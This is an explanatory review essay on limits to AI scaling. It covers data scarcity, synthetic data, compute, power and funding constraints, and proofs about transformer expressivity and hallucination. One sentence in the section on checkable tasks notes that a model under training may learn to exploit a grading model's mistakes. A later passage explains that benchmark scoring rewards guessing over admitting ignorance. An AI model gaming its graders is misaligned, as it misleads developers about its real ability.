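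The same caution applies to *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026), which adds an overfitting term to the scaling formula. The term grows with model size and shrinks with the amount of unique data, so every dataset has a best model size, and going larger doesn't help even with infinite compute. Bryant and Liu fit the constants separately for each training recipe. Their formula also includes the price of data. When data is free, the best split between model size and data is the same as Chinchilla's, and as data gets more expensive, it is better to buy less and repeat it more.

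*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller improvement from training models on each passage twice, once intact and once with some tokens hidden. Hiding tokens makes it harder for the models to rely on memorised details. When added to strong weight decay, this method helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique data.

### Throwing less text away

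Developers discard most of the web before training. One public dataset, DCLM-Baseline, keeps about 1% of Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested whether filtering helps when compute is plentiful. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions of it. They then trained models of different sizes on the sample and on each filtered version until more training stopped helping. The smallest model always did better with most of the filters. Models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better on the unfiltered text than on any of the filtered versions. Some models even improved when the researchers added documents with their words shuffled into random order, perhaps because models can still learn from "France" and "Paris" occurring together.

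*Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) similarly reports that loosening the filter worked better than repeating the best text more often, except with very small pools of data. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) reports the reverse for German models of 350 million parameters, which did best after repeated training on a small, information-rich selection. These results may be compatible, because Mohri and colleagues also found that filtering helped until a model was large enough and had trained enough. They predict that the full 240 trillion tokens of their Common Crawl collection would start to beat a filtered version at around 10³⁰ FLOP. That is 50,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, so no one can yet train at the scale where most of the discarded text would help.

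The table converts these gains into time, on the assumption that training sets would otherwise keep growing 2.4-fold a year.

| Method | Worth this much more data | Time gained |
|---|---|---|
| Using all web text instead of 10% to 40% of it | 2.5 to 10 times | 1 to 2.6 years |
| Strong weight decay and averaged models (Kim and colleagues) | 5.17 times | 1.9 years |
| Hiding some of the input (Xu and colleagues) | 1.3 times | 4 months |

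The rows can't simply be added together, and the gains in the last two come from experiments with only 200 to 400 million unique tokens, roughly a millionth of the estimated stock. Still, the rows show why stretching the supply can't support exponential growth for long. Sustaining that growth would require a source of data that grows along with compute.

### Can models write their own training data?

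Models already generate text, called synthetic data, on the scale of the web. OpenAI's systems reportedly produced 100 billion words a day in 2024, which Villalobos and colleagues calculate as 36.5 trillion a year.

The best-known objection to training on model-generated text is model collapse. In a 2024 paper, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained successive models on the output of earlier ones and found that the text became more uniform and less realistic. Suppose, for example, that one sentence in 10,000 mentions a rare disease, and each new model learns from 10,000 sentences written by the model before it. There is a 37% chance that none of those sentences mentions the disease. If so, a model that learns only from them will never mention it, and neither will its successors. Other rare topics disappear in the same way, so the output becomes more uniform over time.

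Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied, also in 2024, that models collapse when synthetic text replaces human text, but not when developers add it to the human text. In the example, the human sentences about the disease would then stay in every training set. This seems a good answer to the fear that models will get steadily worse, since no developer has a reason to delete the human text. The finding doesn't settle whether synthetic text can make models better.

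There is some evidence that synthetic data can help. Kim and colleagues trained a new model to imitate a finished one of the same design and size, and the new model reached a lower loss. They also trained a single model to imitate a group of eight, and it kept 83% of the benefit of averaging them. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports that AI companies now generate synthetic data as a regular part of their research. How much it improves the largest models is not public. Patel and Han consider this a crucial question, although they have no particular reason to think the gains are small. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that developers used synthetic data to fill specific gaps, such as mathematics or rare languages, and couldn't use it to replace human text in bulk.

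A model without access to outside sources can't supply facts it never learned. It can derive consequences of what it has learned, and if an external check can identify the correct ones, they can be used as new training data.

### Learning from tasks with checkable answers

In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check whether a model's answer is right. Suppose a model solves a type of problem in 1% of its attempts. If it makes 500 attempts, there is a 99% chance that at least one is right, and a proof checker or a set of software tests can find it. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the model towards the successful attempt. The model solves such problems more often and can also solve some harder ones, so the developer repeats the process on those. Nobody has to write out the solutions, so the supply of human text doesn't limit how many the model can learn from. But the model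 learns nothing from problems it never solves, so developers need a supply of problems at the right level of difficulty.

Villalobos and colleagues mention two early successes with synthetic data. AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself, and AlphaGeometry learned to solve geometry problems entirely from synthetic data. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI later built the language models o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series by applying growing amounts of reinforcement learning to the same pretrained model, GPT-4o.

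Developers now spend heavily on this kind of data. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on reinforcement learning environments, which are sets of tasks with automatic scoring. Investors and industry insiders quoted in *Feeding the machine* estimate that AI companies spend more than $10 billion a year in total on training data, much of it on material made by experts. In *A Stargate for Data*, Will Depue credits purpose-made data and tasks with much of the past year's visible progress, including OpenAI's lead in mathematics and Anthropic's in cybersecurity. Success is comparatively easy to check in both fields.

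Other fields have no such checker. A test suite can judge a program in seconds, but a trial of a new drug takes years, and lawyers can reasonably disagree about which of two arguments is better. Developers can ask experts or another model to score the output, but experts are slow and expensive, and a model under training may learn to exploit another model's mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect large gains from this kind of self-improvement to be rare. Villalobos and colleagues considered it an open question in 2024 whether skills learned in mathematics and code carry over to other work. If they do, gains in those two fields would matter much more.

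### A supply limit, with one qualification

The finite amount of text is a supply limit, because finding enough new text would remove it, whereas a fundamental limit would hold with any amount of data. The size of the shortage also depends on the training method. People learn to speak and reason from far fewer words than any language model does, and the experiments with weight decay and averaging show that models can also learn more from the same text.

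Neither more text of the same kind nor synthetic data would give models knowledge that nobody has written down and that no one could work out from existing text, such as how an untested drug affects patients. Villalobos and colleagues expect that models will eventually have to learn from experiments and other contact with the world to know more about it than people do. Developers could supply that data too, but only as fast as someone can run the experiments.

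## Can computing power keep growing?

A developer with unlimited text would still need chips, electricity and money to train on it. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Growth that fast must end eventually, because a few decades of it would exhaust any physical resource. The dispute about limits depends on whether it ends before AI reaches the abilities in question.

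### Heat and the speed of light

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information always releases a minimum amount of heat:

> E = kT ln 2

Erasing one bit of information takes at least kT ln 2 joules of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature (300 kelvins, or 27 °C), this minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The limit applies to any material and chip design, though a computer that never erased information could avoid it in principle.

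Today's chips are nowhere near Landauer's limit. Nvidia's H100, which researchers use as a yardstick for AI compute, draws 700 watts and performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so each operation takes 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules. If each operation erases 1,000 bits (a round number for illustration), the H100 uses about 240,000 times the minimum energy. According to Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), the energy efficiency of training chips improved 1.28-fold a year between 2010 and 2024. At that rate, chips would take about 50 years to reach the limit.

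Conventional transistors will stop improving well before then, because they need far more than the minimum energy to switch reliably, and the wires between them lose energy whenever they carry a signal. Some recent gains also came from storing each number in fewer bits, which lets a chip do more operations per joule but can't continue indefinitely. Developers have been moving from 16 bits to 8, and NVIDIA's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* reports that training with 4-bit numbers is 1.9 times as fast as with 8-bit ones. After 4 bits, only two more halvings are possible, to 2 bits and then to 1.

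The speed of light sets another limit. Training is a long series of updates, and the chips must share the results of each update before starting the next. Epoch AI considers data centres across the United States, joined by an 11,000 km loop of optical fibre. A signal takes 55 milliseconds to go round, and each update needs two trips, so a 300-day run has time for about 240 million updates. With 60 million tokens per update, the model could train on about 10¹⁶ tokens. That is enough for a run of 6 × 10³¹ FLOP, or three million times the compute used for GPT-4.

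Similar delays occur inside a single data centre, because a model processes text one layer at a time and larger models have more layers. Developers can compensate by processing more text in each update, but beyond a certain amount the extra text barely improves the update. Epoch AI estimated that these delays would limit a training run to between 3 × 10³⁰ and 10³² FLOP, and that different network layouts or models with fewer layers could raise the limit. Longer runs would also raise it, but developers avoid runs of more than about nine months because better chips and methods arrive before a longer run finishes.

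### Epoch AI's forecast for 2030

The 2024 study examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. At that rate, a training run in 2030 would use 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times as much as was used to train GPT-4. The table gives the largest run that each constraint would allow.

| Constraint | Largest run by 2030 (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Delays in moving data | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | 150,000 to 5 million |
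| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | 3,000 to 10 million |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | 5,000 to 250,000 |
| Electricity, several US regions | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | 1,000 to 100,000 |
| Electricity, one campus | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ | 500 to 15,000 |

Epoch AI concluded that the run was likely feasible, with electricity as the tightest constraint, followed by chips. It forecast what companies could build and left open whether they would pay for it.

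The electricity estimate starts from Meta's Llama 3.1, whose largest version took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and 27 megawatts to train. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI expected chips to be four times as efficient by then, 8-bit numbers to double the efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these would cut the power needed per unit of compute by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times Llama 3.1's power, or roughly 6 gigawatts. All the data centres in Northern Virginia, the largest hub in the United States, had a total of 5 gigawatts.

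The main difficulty in supplying this much power is construction time rather than money. Epoch AI put the cost of the power at about 40% of the cost of the chips. A gas or solar plant can go up in under two years, but a transmission line takes about ten, and new American power plants were recently waiting an average of five years to connect to the grid.

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that two specialised steps limited the output of AI chips in 2025. One is the packaging that joins processors to memory, and the other is the production of the fast memory itself.

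### The forecast two years later

The largest training run known by mid-2026 was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI. If the largest runs had grown fourfold a year since 2024, they would have reached about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so known runs are a little behind the forecast, though larger ones may be secret. To reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030, they would now have to grow about 4.5-fold a year.

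Construction has kept up better. Epoch AI found that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, reaching the equivalent of 760,000 H100s at Meta's Prometheus site in May 2026. The 2030 run would need the equivalent of almost 20 million. If the doubling continued, one site would have that much by early 2029. Announced plans imply slightly slower growth. Meta's Hyperion, the largest site expected at the start of 2028, would have the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s, compared with about 5 million if the trend held.

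Electricity has not stopped the expansion so far. The world's AI chips needed more than 10 gigawatts in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). By July they drew tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York State, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

A slowdown before 2030 is still quite likely, because the leading companies have grown partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI reports that additions to the world's AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together accounted for 20% to 30% of all AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. If their use grew fourfold a year and the total supply grew 2.5-fold, they would need all of it after about three years.

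Training runs also can't keep getting longer. Epoch AI expects them to reach nine months around 2027, and attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. Developers could make up for the lost growth with more chips, but only if they ordered them early. xAI built its first 100,000-chip cluster in 122 days, but such projects usually take one to two years, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*.

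### Money

Money may well run short before electricity does. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their cash from operations within months. Companies in that position have to draw on savings or raise money from lenders and shareholders, so investors' confidence matters more. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* lists a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons growth might fall below trend.

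The hardware for a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Epoch AI argues that investing even trillions could be sound, because workers worldwide earn about $60 trillion a year and AI that replaced a fraction of their labour would be worth the expense. But this argument depends on scaling producing such AI, which critics doubt. Investors who share that doubt will stop funding larger runs before anyone learns whether scaling would have worked.

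If budgets stopped growing, compute could grow only as fast as chips got cheaper. Epoch AI's study found that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years, or grows 1.4-fold a year. At that rate, a hundredfold increase in training compute would take 13 years, compared with a little over three at the fourfold rate. *Slowdown After 2028* forecasts such a slowdown between 2027 and 2029, and calculates that repeating the increase of the six years after ChatGPT would then take 20 to 25 years.

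### Ord's scaling paradox

More compute helps only if models use it well, and Toby Ord argues in an essay for Forethought that they use it poorly. In OpenAI's 2020 scaling law, the loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, so halving the loss takes about a million times the compute (2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰). Even a 10% reduction takes about eight times the compute. The same experiments imply that halving the loss takes about 2,000 times the data when data is the bottleneck, or 8,000 times the parameters when model size is. Computer scientists seldom regard a problem as tractable if the computation it requires rises as the 20th power of the quality they want.

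This arithmetic is correct, but the result depends on what counts as error. Ord defines accuracy as one divided by the loss, which treats the entire loss as a fault of the model. Under the Chinchilla formula, most of the loss of a model like Chinchilla is irreducible, so no amount of compute could halve the total. But a hundredfold increase in compute halves the part that a better model could remove. Ord observes that the Chinchilla results look even worse than a power law, which is how they would look if part of the loss were irreducible.

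A small fall in the loss can also make a model much more useful. Compute grew 70-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and again from GPT-3 to GPT-4. With an exponent of 0.05, each increase lowers the loss by only 19%, yet users noticed a large improvement each time. Ord accepts this, and suggests that a model's value may rise much faster than technical measures of its quality. If value rises faster than cost, a few companies will each invest as much as they can, which roughly describes the industry.

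Another reply is that better algorithms reduce the compute needed. Ord cites estimates that they cut it by a factor of about three each year. Combined with fourfold annual growth in compute, this gave developers the equivalent of 12 times as much compute every year. Ord objects that a better algorithm only multiplies the compute needed by a constant and leaves the exponent of 20 in place. This is true of any single improvement, but a factor of three every year compounds. A millionfold increase in effective compute takes about ten years from growth in compute alone and about five and a half years with both.

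It is less clear that better algorithms alone could sustain progress if compute stopped growing. The savings from better data and model designs that Patel and Han measured in small models amount to a factor of about 1.9 a year, well short of three. Researchers also need compute to discover and test new algorithms, and some of those algorithms help only in large runs.

### Do reasoning models scale any better?

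OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, improved steadily with more reinforcement learning and more inference compute. Ord points out that the company's charts put compute on a logarithmic scale, so each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying the compute again. The compute needed therefore grows exponentially with accuracy, which is worse than on the loss curve, where it grows as a power of the accuracy. In a later essay, Ord estimated from similar charts that increasing reinforcement learning compute about 10,000-fold brought the same gain as increasing inference compute 100-fold.

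If Ord is right, the progress since o1 may be hard to sustain. Reinforcement learning started from a small base, so companies could multiply the compute for it many times without spending much, but they can no longer do so. Longer reasoning is also expensive to provide, because a developer pays for training once but for inference every time someone uses the model. An ability that depends on very long reasoning might therefore never become cheap enough to use widely.

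Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* disputes the worry about inference. In a comment on it, a reader suggests a test using METR's tasks, which METR grades by how long they take a person. If the cost of running models on the tasks doubles faster than the length of the tasks they can complete, progress is getting more expensive. Some increase in cost is harmless, because people also charge more for longer work. If one model did an hour's work for $10 and a later one did eight hours' work for $80, AI would be no more expensive relative to human labour.

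Some evidence suggests that inference is getting more efficient. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing power came to support nearly twice as much work. Epoch AI also found in May 2026 that demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply, which could lead to a shortage and, for a while, higher prices or rationing. But strong demand does not suggest that customers find the models too expensive to be worthwhile. The argument that recent gains in ability depend on unsustainable inference spending therefore looks weak. This evidence concerns only the cost of using models, so it does not settle whether reinforcement learning will keep producing gains.

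### Dettmers's argument that AGI will not happen

Tim Dettmers, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, is known for methods that let models run with fewer bits per number. In December 2025, Dettmers argued in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* that people who expect AGI treat computation as an abstract idea and forget that it is a physical process. The argument about hardware goes roughly as follows:

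1. A chip has to bring data together before it can process it. Smaller transistors make arithmetic cheap, but they do much less for the cost of moving data, which rises steeply with distance. Memory therefore already fills most of a chip.
2. Steady progress in any field requires exponentially growing resources.
3. For years, exponentially better chips met that need at roughly constant cost. But performance per dollar peaked around 2018, and later gains came from features that designers can add only once, such as faster memory and 8-bit and 4-bit numbers.
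4. Those features are now nearly used up, so further progress requires exponentially growing spending, which will soon become physically infeasible.

Dettmers concluded that there were "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling left". On this view, a superintelligent AI couldn't get past this limit by improving itself, because the transformer (the network design behind language models) and the best ways of running it are already close to the physical optimum.

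Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level chip software at Together AI, published a reply the same month. According to the summary in Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), leading training runs use only about 20% of the arithmetic their chips could do, and inference often uses less than 10%. Fu also expected gains from 4-bit training, and noted that the models of the time had trained on older hardware, before clusters with more than 100,000 of the latest chips arrived.

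Fu's figures are good evidence against an immediate halt, but they also show that the room for improvement is limited. Perfect use of every chip would multiply training compute by five, and 4-bit numbers would multiply it by about two. Together, these gains would sustain fourfold annual growth for less than two years. Each gain can be made only once, as Dettmers says of features such as 4-bit training, so they would delay the slowdown by a few years, and Fu's reply doesn't refute the third step.

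Epoch AI's finding that computing power per dollar doubles every two years seems to contradict the claim of a peak in 2018. Both could be true if the one-off features account for the doubling, in which case the doubling will stop when those features run out. The evidence from 2026 mostly favours Fu. OpenAI's pretraining loss is falling faster than before, and sites several times larger than any that existed when Dettmers wrote are under construction. But Dettmers's two-year prediction runs until December 2027, so it has not yet failed.

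Even if Dettmers is right about chips, that doesn't show that AGI will never happen. AGI would also have to need more compute than anyone will be able to afford, and the essay doesn't estimate how much it needs. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, far less than a single H100, so physics allows general intelligence to run on little power. An argument from the physics of computation alone therefore can't rule AGI out, though the brain's example doesn't show that today's methods can match it. Dettmers discusses the brain only to argue that its energy supply prevents it from growing any larger.

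Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Dettmers counts a system as AGI only if it can also do physical work, and argues that data for training robots costs too much to collect. Someone who defines AGI by intellectual work alone could accept that argument and still expect AGI. The two researchers also agree more about present uses than their titles suggest. In *The End of GPU Scaling?*, a January 2026 podcast, Dettmers and Fu both recommended AI agents to people who can direct them well.

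### Physical limits, prices and delays

Only Landauer's limit and the speed of light are fundamental in the sense that no invention could change them. Both allow training runs far larger than anyone has planned, and Landauer's limit applies only to computers that erase information. Transistors also have physical efficiency limits, but a different kind of hardware might avoid them. No one knows whether such hardware will be ready in time to replace silicon.

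Shortages of power lines, chip packaging and memory delay growth, but companies can shorten the delays by ordering earlier and paying more. Funding depends on what investors expect AI to be worth, so it could shrink within months, or grow just as quickly after an impressive result. The diminishing returns that Ord describes determine how much each improvement costs, and better algorithms keep changing that cost.

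The present growth rate of training compute has a firmer limit than the total amount. If the 6-gigawatt run takes place in 2030, and training compute keeps growing fourfold a year while chips become 1.28 times as efficient each year, the power needed for the largest run would roughly triple annually. Within four years, a single run would draw as much power as the entire United States generated in 2023. Fourfold growth is therefore very unlikely to continue past the mid-2030s, even with unlimited funding, unless chips start to improve much faster. Compute could still grow after that, but more slowly, as new power plants are built and chips improve.

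## Do mathematical proofs set limits that scale cannot remove?

Shortages of text, power and money can stop scaling, but they don't show that more scaling would fail to produce a given ability. A mathematical proof could show this because, unlike an experiment, it also covers models that nobody has built yet. However, a theorem applies only to systems that meet its assumptions, and only to the ability as the theorem defines it. Most of the disagreement about the results below is over how well those assumptions and definitions match real AI systems.

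### What a transformer can compute in one pass

A transformer is a stack of layers. Each layer processes all the tokens of a text at once, its results go to the next layer, and one pass through the stack produces one new token. Because developers fix the number of layers when they design the model, a pass takes the same number of sequential steps for a text of ten tokens as for one of a million.

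Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, used this to prove that a transformer which answers in a single pass can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. Circuits can solve these problems with a fixed number of gate layers, however long the input, and with a number of gates that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. The gates are AND, OR, NOT and MAJORITY, which outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. The class includes some substantial problems, such as multiplying and dividing long numbers.

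*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the simulation at the core of the proof. A small circuit of fixed depth can imitate each operation inside a transformer layer, such as averaging numbers over all the tokens. Because the transformer has a fixed number of layers, stacking these circuits gives a larger circuit, also of fixed depth.

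The theorem assumes that the network stores its numbers with limited precision, which may grow only as the logarithm of the input's length. This allows more precision than real models have, since they use a fixed number of bits. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (Chiang, 2024) extended the result to far higher precision than anyone could use in practice. The limit holds even for the best possible parameters, however the network is trained, so more data wouldn't remove it.

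Merrill and Sabharwal list problems that such a transformer can't solve exactly on long inputs, including checking whether a sentence fits an arbitrary grammar and whether a set of if-then rules is consistent. Their argument assumes that TC⁰ is smaller than P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Most experts believe that TC⁰ is smaller, but Kolaitis and Sengupta note that nobody has proved it.

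### Following a ball under five cups

Suppose five cups stand in a row, with a ball under the cup in position 1. Someone swaps the cups in positions 1 and 3, moves every cup one place to the right (with the last going to the front), swaps positions 2 and 4, and finally swaps positions 2 and 5. The ball moves to position 3, then 4, then 2, then 5. Each step is easy given the one before, but the order matters, so counting how many times each kind of move occurs isn't enough. If a circuit in TC⁰ could solve this problem for lists of any length, TC⁰ would equal NC¹, a class that contains it, which most experts also doubt.

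Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, trained small transformers to combine lists of rearrangements of five objects. Models that had to answer directly mostly got about 20% right, no better than guessing a number from 1 to 5. Models that wrote out the arrangement after each move solved the task. To test whether the extra training information alone explained this success, Li and colleagues gave other models the same intermediate results as training targets but didn't let them write the results down and read them back. Those models still failed. Direct answers were much more accurate when the task was to combine turns of a seven-position dial, where the order of the turns doesn't matter and a model can add them all up at once.

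Writing helps because each new token goes back into the first layer as input. In the proof by Li and colleagues, each written token records the output of one gate in a circuit. To calculate the next gate's output, the model looks up the values it needs among the earlier tokens, combines them and writes the result. Each step runs through all the layers again, so a transformer with few layers can imitate a circuit of any depth if it writes one token per gate.

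Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much transformers gain from different numbers of written steps. The table gives their results for an input of n tokens, except for the last row, which comes from the survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta. The proofs use slightly idealised transformers.

| Steps the model may write | Problems it can solve |
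|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Little more |
| About n | Also the cups, and any other task that needs only a fixed amount of memory |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the class P |
| Unlimited | Everything that any computer can solve |

The one-pass theorem therefore doesn't cover a chatbot that reasons in writing. Merrill and Sabharwal noted in 2022 that a model that reads its own earlier output falls outside their formal setup. The remaining limit is practical, because long written reasoning takes compute and money. Their later paper shows that, for an input of n tokens, about n² steps are enough to find out whether one point in a network of one-way links can be reached from another, but for an input of 10,000 tokens that could mean writing 100 million tokens.

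In their 2022 paper, Merrill and Sabharwal also speculated about a "parallelism tradeoff" that could be an inherent weakness of scaling. Developers can train transformers on enormous amounts of text because the network processes all the tokens at once, but any equally parallel design will probably have similar limits. Reasoning models avoid this weakness by writing their steps one after another, which gives up some of the parallelism when they answer.

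Even without written steps, scale helps more than one might expect from the theorem. A network can combine neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, so 1,000 shuffles take 10 rounds and a million take 20. A few extra layers let a network handle a list twice as long. Every model would fail on some long enough list, but a deeper model could handle that list, so the theorem doesn't show that any single task is beyond all transformers. Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for the grammar and if-then problems.

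These results are about what a model could compute with some setting of its parameters. They don't show whether training will produce that setting. Kolaitis and Sengupta call connecting the theorems to trained models a central challenge for the field.

### Must every model hallucinate?

A language model hallucinates when it states something false as though it were true. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, argue that no model can avoid this entirely. They assume that every question has exactly one correct answer and count any other output as a hallucination.

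Their proof uses diagonalisation, which Georg Cantor invented to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. They consider a table of the answers that every model in some collection gives to every possible question. They then define the "truth" so that it contradicts the first model on the first question, the second model on the second, and so on down the diagonal.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
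|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | no |
| Model 2 | yes | **yes** | no |
| Model 3 | no | yes | **no** |
| Truth | no | no | yes |

Every model on the list is now wrong at least once. If an answer can be any string of text, one can also choose a correct answer to question 3 that differs from the answers of models 1, 2 and 3, a correct answer to question 4 that differs from those of models 1 to 4, and so on. Model 3 is then wrong on every question from the third onwards. This holds whatever the models' size, training data or design.

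Xu and colleagues validly prove that no training method can succeed for every possible set of correct answers. Their proof constructs a set of answers to contradict the models, and nothing connects that set to the facts of chemistry or geography. The proof therefore doesn't support their conclusion that real models must hallucinate about the real world, which they base on their formal world being part of the real one. For any set of correct answers that a computer can calculate, the program that calculates it makes no mistakes.

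A more concrete version uses questions that no computer can always answer. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) uses this to show that any model which always answers yes or no must be wrong about infinitely many programs. If it were wrong about only finitely many, someone could add a list of corrections and get the perfect solver that Turing ruled out. The question is a natural one, since people do ask whether a piece of code will ever finish. But the result applies to every computer program, so the limit isn't specific to language models.

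### Infinitely many errors can still be rare

Suppose people ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that is right on the first 20 questions and wrong on all the others is wrong on infinitely many questions, but a user would see an error only about once in a million questions.

*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea into a reply to Xu and colleagues. It proves that, with enough correct training data, a suitable method can make the probability of hallucination as small as one likes. This holds for any truth and any distribution of questions, even truths for which every model must make infinitely many errors. The paper concludes that if hallucinations are a problem in practice, the cause must be the data or the training method, not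 diagonalisation.

The proof by Suzuki and colleagues doesn't show that real models will become reliable. Its method memorises the training answers to all sufficiently short questions, and works because almost every question people ask will eventually be among them. This takes an impractical amount of data. With an alphabet of 27 characters there are about 4 × 10²⁸ possible strings of 20 characters, and the theorem makes no assumption about which of them are sensible questions. Suzuki and colleagues acknowledge this, and show that no method could do much better without assumptions about the structure of language. One side has therefore proved that errors never vanish and the other that they can become rare, but the error rate of any actual model has to be measured.

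### Facts that nobody could infer

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), an earlier paper, does address how often a model hallucinates. It studies calibrated models, whose probabilities match the frequencies of statements in real text. Pretraining pushes models towards calibration because well-matched probabilities give a lower loss.

Suppose a model writes sentences about people's birthdays, and in new text of this kind 20% of the sentences are about people whose birthdays never appeared in its training data. To match that frequency, the model must also write about such people 20% of the time. It can't work out their birthdays, and a guess is wrong 364 times out of 365, so almost 20% of its sentences will be false even if its training data contained no errors. Kalai and Vempala estimate the share of unseen facts from the share that appear exactly once in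 the training data, because if many facts appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all.

The theorem requires the facts to be arbitrary, meaning that nothing in the training data makes one unseen possibility much more likely than another. Plausible falsehoods must also far outnumber truths. Birthdays meet both conditions, but sums don't, since a model can calculate a sum it has never seen. *Innovation* (2026), which restates the theorem, gives the hallucination rate as roughly the probability of unseen facts, minus an error term. Without a further assumption about the probabilities, the bound stops constraining the hallucination rate once the training set is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements.

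More data would reduce this kind of hallucination by covering more facts. Progress could be slow, because there are many obscure facts and each has to be collected separately. Mohsin and colleagues cite a finding that GPT-4's factual precision was over 90% for very popular people but below 40% for people whose Wikipedia pages had fewer than ten views a day.

### What changes if a model can decline to answer

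A program that answers from a table of checked facts, and otherwise replies "I don't know", never hallucinates. Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers doesn't hallucinate, and that their theorem applies only to models that eventually answer questions outside their training data. Kalai and Vempala's theorem doesn't apply to models that decline to answer either, because such models no longer reproduce the frequencies of ordinary text, in which people seldom write that they don't know a fact such as a stranger's birthday.

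*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that models still guess, even though abstaining is easy, because of how developers test them. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, even a random guess at someone's birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, so a model that always guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable one that admits ignorance. Mohsin and colleagues list eight widely cited tests that are scored this way, including MMLU-Pro and SWE-bench. If a test took away three points for each wrong answer, guessing would raise a model's expected score only when it was more than 75% confident.

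Abstaining doesn't give the model the missing information, and a model that abstains too often is useless. But the option to abstain replaces the claim that falsehoods are inevitable with a much less alarming one, that a model can't correctly state arbitrary facts it has never encountered. A model that can search the web may not even have that problem. Xu and colleagues state that their main theorem doesn't apply when a model gets information about the truth from outside its training examples. A reliable source about the question would be enough to escape the diagonal argument, but a calculator alone would not, since a model with a calculator is still a computer program.

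### Can a machine learn human-like behaviour from examples?

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij and colleagues claim a limit on learning, whereas the proofs discussed so far concern what a model can compute or know. They conclude that building a system with human-like cognition by training it on data is computationally intractable, and that any system produced this way in the near future will be at best a "decoy".

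Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer under very favourable conditions, who can sample as many examples of human behaviour as time allows. Each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. The engineer has to find a program, no longer than some fixed length, that behaves like a person slightly more often than chance. They prove that no efficient method can do this in general, unless efficient randomised methods also exist for a large class of famously hard problems (the NP-hard ones). Almost no computer scientist expects such methods to exist.

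The proof shows that an efficient learning method would also solve an NP-hard problem efficiently. The problem concerns a source of examples for which either a short program predicts every example perfectly or no reasonably short program does better than chance. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that telling these two cases apart is NP-hard. Anyone with the engineer's learning method could easily tell them apart by running it on the source and testing the resulting program on fresh examples. If the program did better than chance, the source would have to be the predictable kind.

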